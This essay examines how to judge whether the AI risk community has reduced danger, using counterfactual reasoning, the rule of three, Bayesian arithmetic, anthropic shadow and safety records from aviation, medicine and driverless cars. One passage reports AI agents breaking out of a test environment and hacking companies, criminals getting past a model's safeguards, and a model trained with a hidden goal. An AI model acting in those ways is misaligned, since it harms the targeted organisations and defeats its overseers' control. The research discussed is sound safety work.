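# Has the AI risk community achieved anything, and what would count as evidence that it has?

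## What is the AI risk community being asked to show?

The AI risk community is the network of researchers, funders, advocates and company staff who work mainly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from artificial intelligence. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or permanent ruin on a comparable scale. Members of the community have no common employer or programme, and they disagree about how likely disaster is. Outsiders and some insiders regularly ask them to name a harm they have stopped or slowed.

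The organised part of the field dates from 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He first meant it to build safe advanced AI, and it turned to the dangers only later (Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He had money for a few people for three years, and he hired three researchers who at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement (Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as the key early funders. The whole network probably had a few dozen people in the 2000s.

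The field grew after Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) and the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Elon Musk praised the book and then gave what Ough calls the first major funding for work on AI safety. Large AI companies built safety teams, and in 2021 former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. The British government held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and set up its own testing institute the same year. Organisations with a safety focus had about 400 full-time equivalent staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, by a rough count that misses many academics and includes some people who spend only part of their time on the subject. The field is still "a small world", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

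### The demand, from 2011 to 2026

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, discussed the Singularity Institute with Tallinn. Tallinn said he would like to see research on "tripwires", mechanisms that automatically shut an AI down if its behaviour strays from what its makers expect (GiveWell, 2011). He granted that the exact value of such tools is hard to assess because nobody knows how soon they will be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was "exactly my issue".

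A year later, Karnofsky (2012) published the full complaint in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he declined to recommend the institute, a charity with a 2009 budget of $541,080. He wrote that its achievements fell short of its ambitions and that it had committed to "no clear metrics or goals" beyond such things as a new website and more papers. He also found it resistant to feedback loops, meaning chances to learn from the world whether its work was any good. He guessed that the institute's theory would have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect it did have would raise the risk. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and broadly conceded that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered.

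Bostrom's institute had hardly better measures of its progress. He kept a running score for it on a whiteboard, but told Ough that how the metric worked was "shrouded in mystery". When the institute closed in 2024, its farewell statement (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024) listed among its major contributions showing that rigorous research on humanity's big-picture questions was possible at all. That may well be true, but a reader could accept it and still believe that the world is as dangerous as before.

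The same demand appeared in April 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, had conceded that he was wrong to dismiss the subject in 2015. One commenter, who admitted knowing little about the field's daily work, was willing to grant that the community had foreseen AI's progress but asked what it had changed. MIRI had existed for 25 years and Redwood Research, a technical safety group, for five, but the commenter could not name a breakthrough by either in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the values of the people they serve.

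The rest of the comment considered what would have happened without these people. The commenter found Redwood's methods for measuring and checking rogue behaviour interesting, but argued that any company that wants a reliable product has reason to develop such methods itself. Companies would also have paid for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because customers dislike products whose workings they can't see. The public already knew the idea of dangerous AI from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984). Popes and UN officials might have voiced concern about AI anyway once chatbots became good.

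Several people answered the sceptic, but they addressed different objections. One pointed out that researchers had used interpretability tools to uncover a hidden goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The sceptic thought the exercise artificial, comparable to killing cancer cells in a dish. Another participant then said that the argument had strayed from the question of whether the community had made interpretability start sooner or grow faster, which the tools' success could not settle.

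The most useful evidence in the thread is a rough tally of citations to each company's recent interpretability papers, presented alongside an outside rating of the companies' safety practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI ranked far ahead of the rest. If commercial motive alone drove the research, companies selling similar products should do similar amounts of it, but they don't. This is the right kind of comparison, though the tally came from a quick search and cannot separate the influence of safety-minded staff from differences in company size or research tradition.

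A different defender pointed to better-staffed government institutes, independent evaluators such as METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do), training programmes and policy advocacy. The defender conceded that some of this would have happened anyway, but said that some would not have, and that it was better to have these things earlier. A third reader objected that these were all intermediate steps, while the sceptic had asked about final outcomes. The defender replied that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

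The reply is logically sound. If the probability of an AI catastrophe before 2026 was close to zero, nobody could have lowered it by much, so the lack of a prevented catastrophe isn't evidence for or against the community. But later events soon weakened the reply. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists incidents that became public over the following summer: OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, criminals had got past Anthropic's safeguards to carry out cyberattacks, and Google's models had hacked three companies. None of these was a catastrophe, and by Millar's account Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still held in September that AI was misaligned enough to do catastrophic damage but not quite capable enough. The defender's point therefore still holds for the largest harms but not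 for smaller ones, because there are now events that somebody might have prevented but nobody did.

### Four questions inside one

"What have you achieved?" sounds like a single question. The people who ask it usually want answers to four.

1. Did anything change in what people, companies, governments or AI systems do?
2. Did that change reduce harm, or the probability of harm?
3. Would it have happened anyway?
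4. Was the net effect good, once the damage done along the way is counted?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Government AI institutes are a real change, for example, but their creation doesn't show whether they have made anyone safer. In 2012, Karnofsky doubted that the Singularity Institute had changed much and suspected that any net effect would be bad. The forum commenter of 2026 mostly questioned whether things would have happened anyway. Others argue that the community has done net harm. One of them, henryaj, argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that safety-minded researchers helped build the thing they feared, but admits that what would have happened otherwise is unknown.

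A counterfactual is what would have happened without the action being judged. Nobody can observe it, so people estimate it from comparisons, such as the one between companies above, or from evidence about what the decision-makers were planning before somebody intervened. Attribution is the separate question of how much of a change a particular actor caused. Suppose an outside tester and a company's own engineers both find the same flaw, and either report would have been enough to stop a launch. The launch would still have stopped without the tester, so the tester made no counterfactual difference, and the same is true of the engineers. Yet the two reports together plainly stopped the launch, and it would be odd to give credit to no one.

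Attribution is also difficult because honest accounts of who achieved what are scarce. Organisations that raise money have a reason to claim too much credit, but there are also reasons to claim too little. One participant in the forum thread remarked that effective altruism has a bad name in some places, so a policy may do better if nobody can trace it to the movement.

### Following one test along the chain

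Evaluators in many fields describe results as a chain from outputs to intermediate outcomes to final outcomes. An output is something the work produces directly, such as a paper, a test, a trained researcher or a draft law. An intermediate outcome is a change in what people, companies, governments or AI systems do. A final outcome is less harm, or a lower probability of harm, than there would otherwise have been.

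In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator tests an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) and finds that it will guide a novice through an attack on a waterworks' control system. The evaluator's report is an output. In response, the company delays the launch by eight weeks and trains the model to refuse such requests. The changes in the company's conduct and then in the model's behaviour are intermediate outcomes. The final outcome is a lower probability that somebody poisons a city's water.

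The chain can fail at any step. The company might have postponed the launch anyway because it was short of computing power. A user may get past the new refusals by rephrasing the request, or the attacker may turn to a rival's model that nobody tested.

Some made-up numbers show what is at stake in each joint. Say there is a 30% chance that, without the report, the company would have launched the model unrepaired. Say an unrepaired model carries a 2% chance of leading to a serious attack, and the repair halves that. The report then lowers the probability of an attack by

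0.30 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.003,

or three in a thousand. If such an attack would kill 10,000 people, the report saves 30 lives in expectation, which is a splendid return on a few weeks of testing. It is also invisible. In 98 worlds out of 100 there would have been no attack even with the unrepaired model and no report, and nobody can point to the 30 people. Now suppose the delay tempts a rival to rush out a worse model, which adds 0.004 to the probability of an attack somewhere. The test worked, the company listened, the model improved, and the world became slightly more dangerous.

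Advocates and sceptics mostly disagree about whether intermediate outcomes lead to final ones. The defender in the forum thread cited institutes, evaluators and training programmes, and had good grounds for saying that they exist. MATS, a research fellowship, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Someone who already believes that more safety researchers mean less danger will see that figure as nearly enough evidence that the community has reduced the danger. A sceptic who doubts that link will see only evidence that the programme trains safety researchers, so each side finds the other obtuse.

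Insiders' accounts of success also describe the early and middle steps of the chain and assume the last one. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024 to imagine that the community's efforts had averted a catastrophe, and to say what it had done. They mostly named technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. These are reasonable guesses about what would help, but the interviewer had asked them to assume that the community's work succeeded. When asked about mistakes, some of the same people named support for the leading AI companies and the race that followed, which is a worry about the community's net effect.

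It is also hard to know what the company would have decided without the report, and the company tends to hold the evidence. An episode from November 2026 illustrates this, though it concerned the speed of AI research rather than a launch. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to measure how much AI was accelerating the company's work, and Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the result as proprietary.

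### How literally to take the demand

The best reason to demand evidence of achievement is that money and talent have other uses. The forum commenter thought that malaria nets and campaigns against caged hens would have done more good. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed (2023) asked what "material outcomes" the field was producing, and worried that its priorities would make documented problems, such as discriminatory hiring software, a lower priority. Even Johnston (2026), who defends the field's advocates against an industry-backed campaign in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, grants that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

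The point matters more because the stakes are so large. Karnofsky (2016) recalls MIRI supporters telling him that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion lives is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. If future generations count too, the chance can be almost arbitrarily small and the expected value still enormous. No failure could count against a cause defended this way, because failures only make a small probability smaller. The cause could absorb every available researcher and dollar without ever having to justify their use. Karnofsky rejected the argument in 2012, and noted that the most prominent people around the institute rejected it too.

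Timing is one reason not to take the demand literally. If nobody could recover from the feared event, proof at the final outcome would come too late to be useful. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people cannot put off preparing until a superintelligence is already trying to kill them. Successful preparation also tends to make the danger look imaginary afterwards (the preparedness paradox).

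This argument seems right, but it rules out less than its supporters sometimes suppose. It shows that the community shouldn't be asked to point to a catastrophe it prevented, though people can still ask for evidence of the earlier steps towards prevention. Karnofsky originally asked for this more modest kind of evidence. He suggested that the Singularity Institute win endorsements from people who were hard to impress, or produce some harmless innovation that outsiders would recognise as one. Tallinn's tripwires could have met a similar standard. Nobody in 2011 could say when the world would need them, but somebody could have built one, tested it on a program that was trying to evade it, and published how often it failed.

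## Why is it hard to prove that a disaster was prevented?

If a disaster doesn't happen, a prevention programme may have worked, the danger may have been imaginary, or the danger may have been real and everybody was lucky. Anyone who wants credit for prevention needs evidence that distinguishes these cases, and a run of years without a disaster is poor evidence because it could occur in all three.

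### When preparation works

The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation makes a danger look imaginary afterwards. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it appeared within weeks. According to Munshi (2020), in *The 'prevention paradox'*, by May 2020 people had begun to say that governments had grossly overreacted, and a few early calls to end the lockdowns had become a clamour. Fawcett (2020), in *Weaponizing the paradox of prevention*, expected doubts about the need for the effort to grow with its success. The same thing happens more slowly with vaccines. Munshi cites Darrell Hudson, a public health professor, who observes that most people have never met anyone with polio or smallpox and so start to wonder what the vaccines are for.

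The paradox is partly an error of judgement, which is how people usually describe it. Someone who sees few deaths and concludes that the virus was mild has forgotten to account for the lockdown. But successful prevention also leaves us with less information, as Boudry's article *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it* points out. A country that never let the virus spread doesn't know how many people it would have killed, so it lacks the evidence that would correct its sceptics if they are wrong.

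A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that leads people to act so that it fails. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its inhabitants mend their ways, and God spares the city. Many people describe the warnings about the year 2000 computer bug in the same way. The idea overlaps with the preparedness paradox, but a self-defeating prophecy concerns whether a forecast came true, while the preparedness paradox concerns how serious people later think the danger was. Either can occur without the other. A levee may protect a valley for so long that people forget about floods and build houses on the flood plain, even if nobody had forecast a flood. A forecast of heavy traffic at noon may fail because it sends drivers out early, without making anyone take traffic jams less seriously.

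The term "prevention paradox" in Munshi's headline comes from a different idea. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that a preventive measure can bring large benefits to a population but very little to each person who takes part, a point also made in Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*. For example, many hundreds of people must wear seat belts to prevent one death. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* and other works use the term for a related observation, that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk because there are so many of them. If 1,000 people face a 10% risk and 100,000 people face a 1% risk, the small group will have about 100 cases and the large group about 1,000.

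Rose's paradox explains why prevention is unpopular, but it does not make prevention harder to prove. Researchers can, for example, compare deaths among people who wear seat belts with deaths among people who don't. Rose (1985) also pointed out, in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a cause, comparisons within that population cannot detect it. Everyone in Scotland drinks soft water, so researchers recognised its possible harm only when they compared regions across the United Kingdom. A programme against a worldwide catastrophe has the same problem, because there is no second Earth without the programme to compare with ours.

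### How little a quiet decade rules out

Doctors face a similar question when a new procedure has harmed nobody so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were claiming series of operations without a single death. They recommended the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is no higher than about 3/n.

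The derivation is short. Let p be the probability of the event in one trial, and suppose that p stays the same and that the trials are independent. One trial passes quietly with probability 1 − p, so all n do with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would be only a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

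*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary wards. None of the first 100 patients comes to harm. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk of harm is about 3%, so the policy could still badly harm about one patient in 34.

If each year counts as a trial, ten years are too few for the approximation, which is meant for more than 30 trials. The exact formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259, so ten quiet years rule out only annual risks above about 26%. Even if a disaster had a 20% chance of happening each year, about one decade in nine would still pass without one. Ruling out an annual risk of 2% takes 148 quiet years. Makers of driverless cars can gather trials faster by logging test miles on many cars at once, but we can't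 do the same with years because we have only one world to observe.

The assumption that p stays the same is doubtful for any technology that changes quickly. If p can change, a decade without a disaster limits only the combined risk of those ten years. Nine years with no risk, followed by one year with a 95% risk, would also pass without a disaster 5% of the time. A long period without a disaster while AI systems are weak is therefore very weak evidence about the risk in the first year with strong ones.

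Treating the upper bound as an estimate would also be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has caused none in 167. The observed frequency is therefore zero, while the rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. Neither is a sensible guess at the new agent's rate. The paper instead starts with a prior, a statement of what one believes before seeing the data, centred on the old agent's rate. After the 167 patients, the 95% bound was 0.11%.

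The prior matters most when there are few trials. With ten trials, Winkler and colleagues found that the standard priors for expressing ignorance gave bounds from nearly zero to 23.8%. A decade without a catastrophe therefore can't by itself justify the claim that the annual risk might as well be 26%, or the claim that it must be zero.

### Did the programme work?

The rule of three puts an upper limit on how large a risk could be. Saying that a programme prevented a disaster means saying that it lowered the risk, and to support that, one has to compare the record we would expect if the programme worked with the one we would expect if it did nothing.

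Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of striking in any year if nobody acts. A programme either halves this to 1% or has no effect, and an observer starts out at 50% on whether it works. Ten quiet years follow. The probability of that is 0.99^10 = 0.904 if the programme works and 0.98^10 = 0.817 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, which weights each hypothesis by how probable it made the evidence, the observer's belief that the programme works becomes

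0.904 / (0.904 + 0.817) = 0.525.

A decade without a disaster has raised the observer's confidence that the programme works from 50% to only 52.5%. Reaching 95% would take about 290 years without a disaster. Even if the programme works, the remaining risk of 1% a year leaves only about a 5% chance of going that long without one.

A disaster is stronger evidence than a quiet year. Because a disaster is twice as probable in any given year if the programme does nothing, a single one lowers the observer's confidence that the programme works from 50% to 33%. It would then take about 68 quiet years to return to 50%. But one disaster doesn't show that the programme was useless, since 33% is still well above zero.

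Prevention is much easier to show when the harm is common. Suppose a region's factories would have 20 serious accidents a year without a safety programme and 10 with one that works, and they have 10 in the programme's first year. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, gives exactly 10 accidents a probability of 12.5% if the programme works and 0.58% if it doesn't. That ratio of about 21.5 to one would raise a 50% belief that the programme works to about 96%. Both programmes halve the harm, but one year of accident counts provides about as much evidence as 300 years without a catastrophe, because accidents happen often enough to count.

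Drug-safety reviewers make a similar calculation. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends working out how likely the observed number of adverse events would be by chance, given the usual rate among similar patients, then repeating the calculation with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten, in case many went unreported. Underreporting could also mislead the observer of the factories, who would arrive at the same 96% if the programme had only taught managers to hide half their accidents.

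### Was there ever any danger?

Both examples assumed that the danger was real. A sceptic doesn't assume this, so the calculation should include the possibility that there was no danger. We can start with equal belief in three hypotheses: there was no danger, there was a 2% annual risk of disaster and the programme halved it, or there was a 2% annual risk and the programme did not change it. Ten years then pass without a disaster.

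| Hypothesis | Annual risk | Probability of ten quiet years | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 0% | 1.000 | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Danger halved | 1% | 0.904 | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| Danger untouched | 2% | 0.817 | 33.3% | 30.0% |

The absence of a disaster is very weak evidence that there was never any danger, because without a danger there would certainly have been no disaster. It barely changes the probability that advocates reduced a real danger. That explanation becomes more likely compared with a danger that nobody reduced, but less likely compared with no danger, and the two effects roughly cancel. So advocates can't cite the absence of a disaster as proof that they succeeded.

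The preparedness paradox is therefore partly rational. It is correct to become slightly more doubtful about a danger after ten quiet years, but people make the mistake of becoming much more doubtful. Someone who began with a 10% belief that there was no danger, and split the remaining 90% evenly among the other possibilities, should end the decade with an 11.4% belief that there was none.

Quiet years count more heavily against larger forecasts. If the advocates had put the annual risk at 20% and claimed to have cut it to 10%, the same ten quiet years would leave a probability of about 69% that there was no danger, 24% that the danger was halved and 7% that it was unchanged. Advocates who announce a very high annual risk should accept that a quiet decade weakens their case. If they put the risk at 2%, a quiet decade does little to weaken or support their case.

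### When nobody would be left to keep the record

Extinction raises a further difficulty because no one survives to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the historical record misleading, since people can only find a past that was compatible with their own existence. They call the part of history that people could not have observed the anthropic shadow.

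Ćirković and colleagues' simplest model concerns a single possible catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, with a 50% chance of happening in some period and a 10% chance that humanity survives it. Across 1,000 planets facing this risk, the eruption would happen on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 planets with people on them, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high, and this factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero. They conclude that nobody should have any confidence in estimates drawn from history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

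They were thinking mainly of natural hazards, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and noted that deep history is usually little help in estimating the risk from man-made ones. Others have extended this reasoning to the Cold War. *Nuclear fine tuning* cites the known close calls and argues that the lack of a global nuclear catastrophe in our world doesn't show that the risk was low.

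Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But he argues that long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and that the two effects cancel. In his view, anyone who corrects for the shadow is accounting for only the first effect.

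Once the number of eruptions is known, the deadliness of each makes no difference to the estimate of their rate. Suppose a people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. The true rate might be 1 in 11, as it appears, or 1 in 2, as the correction by a factor of 5.5 would suggest. The probability of exactly one eruption in 11 periods is 0.0054 at a rate of 1 in 2 and 0.386 at 1 in 11. The probability that they also survived is each figure multiplied by 0.1, the chance of living through one eruption. Because the 0.1 applies to both rates, it cancels out, and the evidence favours the apparent rate by about 72 to one.

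Much of the dispute is over which analogy to trust. If someone fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, catching only big fish is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on how the person got the net. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that there are no small fish. He thinks survival is like the net designed for the pond, because a long-lived species is much more likely to exist where catastrophes are rare.

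Thomas acknowledges that one step in the argument can be disputed, because a fatal eruption affects how many people exist to observe it, whereas an ordinary coin toss doesn't. He answers by imagining a Martian called Jill, who watches the Earth from safety and would have survived to see a fatal eruption. She and Jack, who lives on Earth, know the same facts about its eruptions, so Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ. The wider debate about such reasoning continues. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that in ordinary statistics the data one might have had instead are hypothetical, but in these problems other people really do have them.

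Thomas also re-examines an earlier attempt to get round the shadow. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) wanted to put a limit on how often the universe produces events that would destroy the Earth and everything near it. To avoid relying on survival alone, they reasoned from when planets form, and concluded with 95% confidence that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas instead uses the fact that no such event has happened here in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. He applies the rule of three again, dividing 13.7 billion by three, and gets a minimum average gap of about 4.5 billion years.

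Thomas's argument seems stronger, but the dispute makes very little difference for a young technology. If the shadow were total, ten years without extinction would provide no evidence, and the three hypotheses in the table would stay at a third each. If Thomas is right, they move to 37%, 33% and 30%. The shadow doesn't apply to a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people, because billions of others would survive to observe it.

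### "You cannot see what we prevented"

The absence of a disaster doesn't prove that someone prevented it, because it might not have happened anyway. In an old joke, a man throws powder out of a train window to keep elephants away, and he takes their absence as proof that the powder works, even though there are no elephants within a thousand miles.

People who work on AI risk could go on claiming to be right whatever happens. If there is no catastrophe, they could say they prevented it, and if there is one, they could say they warned everybody and should have had more money. Because this argument fits every outcome, it gives no reason to believe them.

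When a sceptic asks for proof of lives saved, an advocate can fairly answer that nobody can observe a prevented catastrophe. But the advocate can't then treat the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of success. If years without a catastrophe are too weak as evidence to show that the work failed, they are also too weak to show that it succeeded, so the advocate needs other evidence.

If someone has prevented an AI disaster, there should be evidence of it besides the disaster's absence. Similarly, if a man's powder really keeps elephants away from trains, elephants in a zoo should back away from it, and trains that carry none should occasionally meet an elephant.

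Take the hypothetical evaluator of the previous section, whose report led a company to repair a model that would have guided a novice through an attack on a waterworks. If the report really made an attack less likely, several other things should be true:

- Novices who use the unrepaired model should get further in a mock attack than novices who don't, and there should be signs that somebody out there wants to try.
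- The company's plans from before the report should include a launch without the repair.
- The repaired model should keep refusing when testers rephrase the request.
- Would-be attackers should get more help from comparable models that nobody repaired, and they shouldn't simply be able to switch to one of those.

Any of these could turn out to be false even if the city's water stays clean, and that would weaken the claim. The first also helps test the sceptic's hypothesis, which the lack of a disaster slightly favoured, because there should be few signs of danger if there is none.

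Some of these signs are common enough to count. Suppose we would expect 20 failed attacks a year if a programme had no effect and 10 if it worked, and that this year there were 10. As with the factories, the probability that the programme halved the number of failed attacks rises from 50% to 96%. Its effect on disasters is less certain, because it might stop the clumsy attackers but not the dangerous one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that halving failed attacks also halves the risk of a successful one, and that the programme could not halve that risk any other way. The probability that it halved the risk then rises from 35% to 67% in a single year. Ten years without a successful attack would have raised it by only two or three percentage points.

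A low count of harms is evidence of safety only if people were looking for harms. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers that when a trial reports no harm, they should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents say they have had no burglary, burglary there is rare, provided that they are telling the truth, but if only 10% have answered, it is much harder to tell how common burglary is. When a company reports no serious misuse of its model, outsiders learn very little unless they know how many conversations it checked and what it was checking for.

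Advocates also have to say in advance which result would count against them. Otherwise they can read a fall in reported incidents as a sign that the programme is working, and a rise as a sign that it has made people better at spotting incidents. Either reading might be correct in a given case, but advocates who choose between them after seeing the number can count either result as a success, so the number is not evidence that the programme works.

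## How do other safety fields measure success?

People can judge airline safety by counting deaths because airlines carry so many passengers. That method doesn't work for a nuclear power station, because a badly run one may go decades without an accident. Between these extremes, safety specialists look for something common enough to count and close enough to the harm to matter, though their choices have sometimes misled them badly.

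### Airline deaths

Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Jan Reig Torra measure the safety of air travel by dividing passenger deaths by passenger boardings. According to the MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, the worldwide risk fell from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement, or about 7% a year. Other analysts use deaths per billion passenger miles or fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, but Barnett prefers boardings because they give a passenger's chance of dying on a flight. Many crashes happen near take-off or landing, so an airline that replaced short flights with long ones could look safer per mile even if each flight stayed as dangerous as before.

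Barnett and Reig Torra compare airline safety across countries as well as decades. In 2018–2022 the countries with the worst records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as those with the best. Airlines everywhere buy their planes from much the same manufacturers, so the gap suggests that differences in training, maintenance and oversight explain much of it.

Even this measure depends on very few events. In the two safer groups of countries, 153 passengers died in five years, 123 of them in one China Eastern Airlines crash in 2022. The risk there was about one death per 80 million boardings, but would have been about one per 400 million without that crash. In January 2025, after the period these figures cover, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, and more than 60 people died (Fortune, 2025).

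The measure also covers only the harms that researchers choose to include. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that about 4,760 people died worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022 because of Covid-19 infections passed on aboard aircraft. They report these deaths separately from the main series, which covers accidents and deliberate attacks. This makes sense for studying crashes, but a reader who saw only the main series would think those years unusually safe.

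The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team is a useful comparison for the AI risk community because it also brought together people from many organisations to reduce a danger. In February 1997, after a run of crashes, a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Government and industry formed the team that year and adopted the target, which the people who nominated the team for an award recalled had seemed "quite a stretch". According to slides from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, members analysed data, agreed on problems and remedies, and then put the remedies into practice. NASA reports that by 2008 the risk was 83% lower than a decade earlier, though a falling death rate doesn't show who deserves the credit.

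The team had therefore set a numerical target and a deadline in advance, which few organisations do, and the reported result met the target. The claim that the team caused the improvement is weaker. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes the 83% fall to the team's safety measures, while *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)* attributes it to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The original target was also for fatal accidents, whereas both sources report the result for fatalities. A crash that kills two people and one that kills 200 count equally in the first measure but not in the second.

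Barnett's 7% annual decline in risk provides a rough counterfactual. At that rate, 48% of the original risk (0.93^10) would have remained after ten years. The United States ended the decade with 17%, so something beyond the ordinary trend seems to have happened. But the team's figure is for the United States, while Barnett's trend is worldwide, and a target set just after a bad spell is easier to reach because bad spells tend to end anyway.

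The team's next goal, to cut the risk by at least 50% between 2010 and 2025, looks weaker by the same check. A 7% annual fall for fifteen years would cut the risk by 66%, so the team could meet this target while doing worse than the trend. However, the US risk was already so low by 2010 that the trend may have been harder to keep up. With so few fatal crashes left to study, the team has turned to finding risks before they cause accidents.

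### A drug that calmed the heart and killed the patient

Aviation researchers can't compare the United States with an otherwise identical country in which the safety team never met. Medical researchers come close to this kind of comparison by assigning patients at random to a drug or a placebo. The two groups then differ only by chance and by the treatment, so the placebo group shows roughly what would have happened without the drug.

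In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They also had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed obvious that these would save lives. The extra beats were a surrogate measure, which is something people measure in place of a harm because they think it predicts the harm. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the trial of that name, which tested whether suppressing the beats would improve survival.

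The researchers enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate improved as intended. But after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. That is about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo.

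An individual doctor probably could not have noticed the harm. Patients on the drugs had no more fainting, heart failure or need for pacemakers than patients on placebo, so nonfatal events gave no warning. A doctor who treated a hundred patients would have seen steadier heart traces and about eight deaths, among people who had recently had heart attacks. Only the comparison with the placebo group showed that this was five more deaths than expected without the drugs.

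A surrogate that predicts harm well in untreated patients can fail to predict it once doctors treat the surrogate. The extra beats might be a sign of a damaged heart but not the cause of death, in which case suppressing them would not help. The drug might also harm the patient in another way. The researchers could not explain the extra deaths when they published their analysis. They went on to test a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that trial early as well, after more patients died on the drug than on placebo in the first two weeks.

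Many of the AI risk community's results are surrogates in this sense, since a model's score on a safety test is useful only if raising the score also reduces harm. The heart trial shows that a strong correlation and a plausible mechanism aren't enough to establish this. Researchers have to change the surrogate and then count the harm, which they can do only if the harm is common enough.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

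Road deaths are common in total but rare per mile. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher.

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This estimate uses the rule of three, with each mile as a trial. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

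The test would also usually fail a car that is half as deadly as human drivers and would save thousands of lives a year. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles, so this car would cause about 1.5. By the Poisson distribution, it would have only a 22% chance of causing none. Each death during the test lengthens it without proving that the car is worse than a human. After one death, the same standard requires about 435 million miles.

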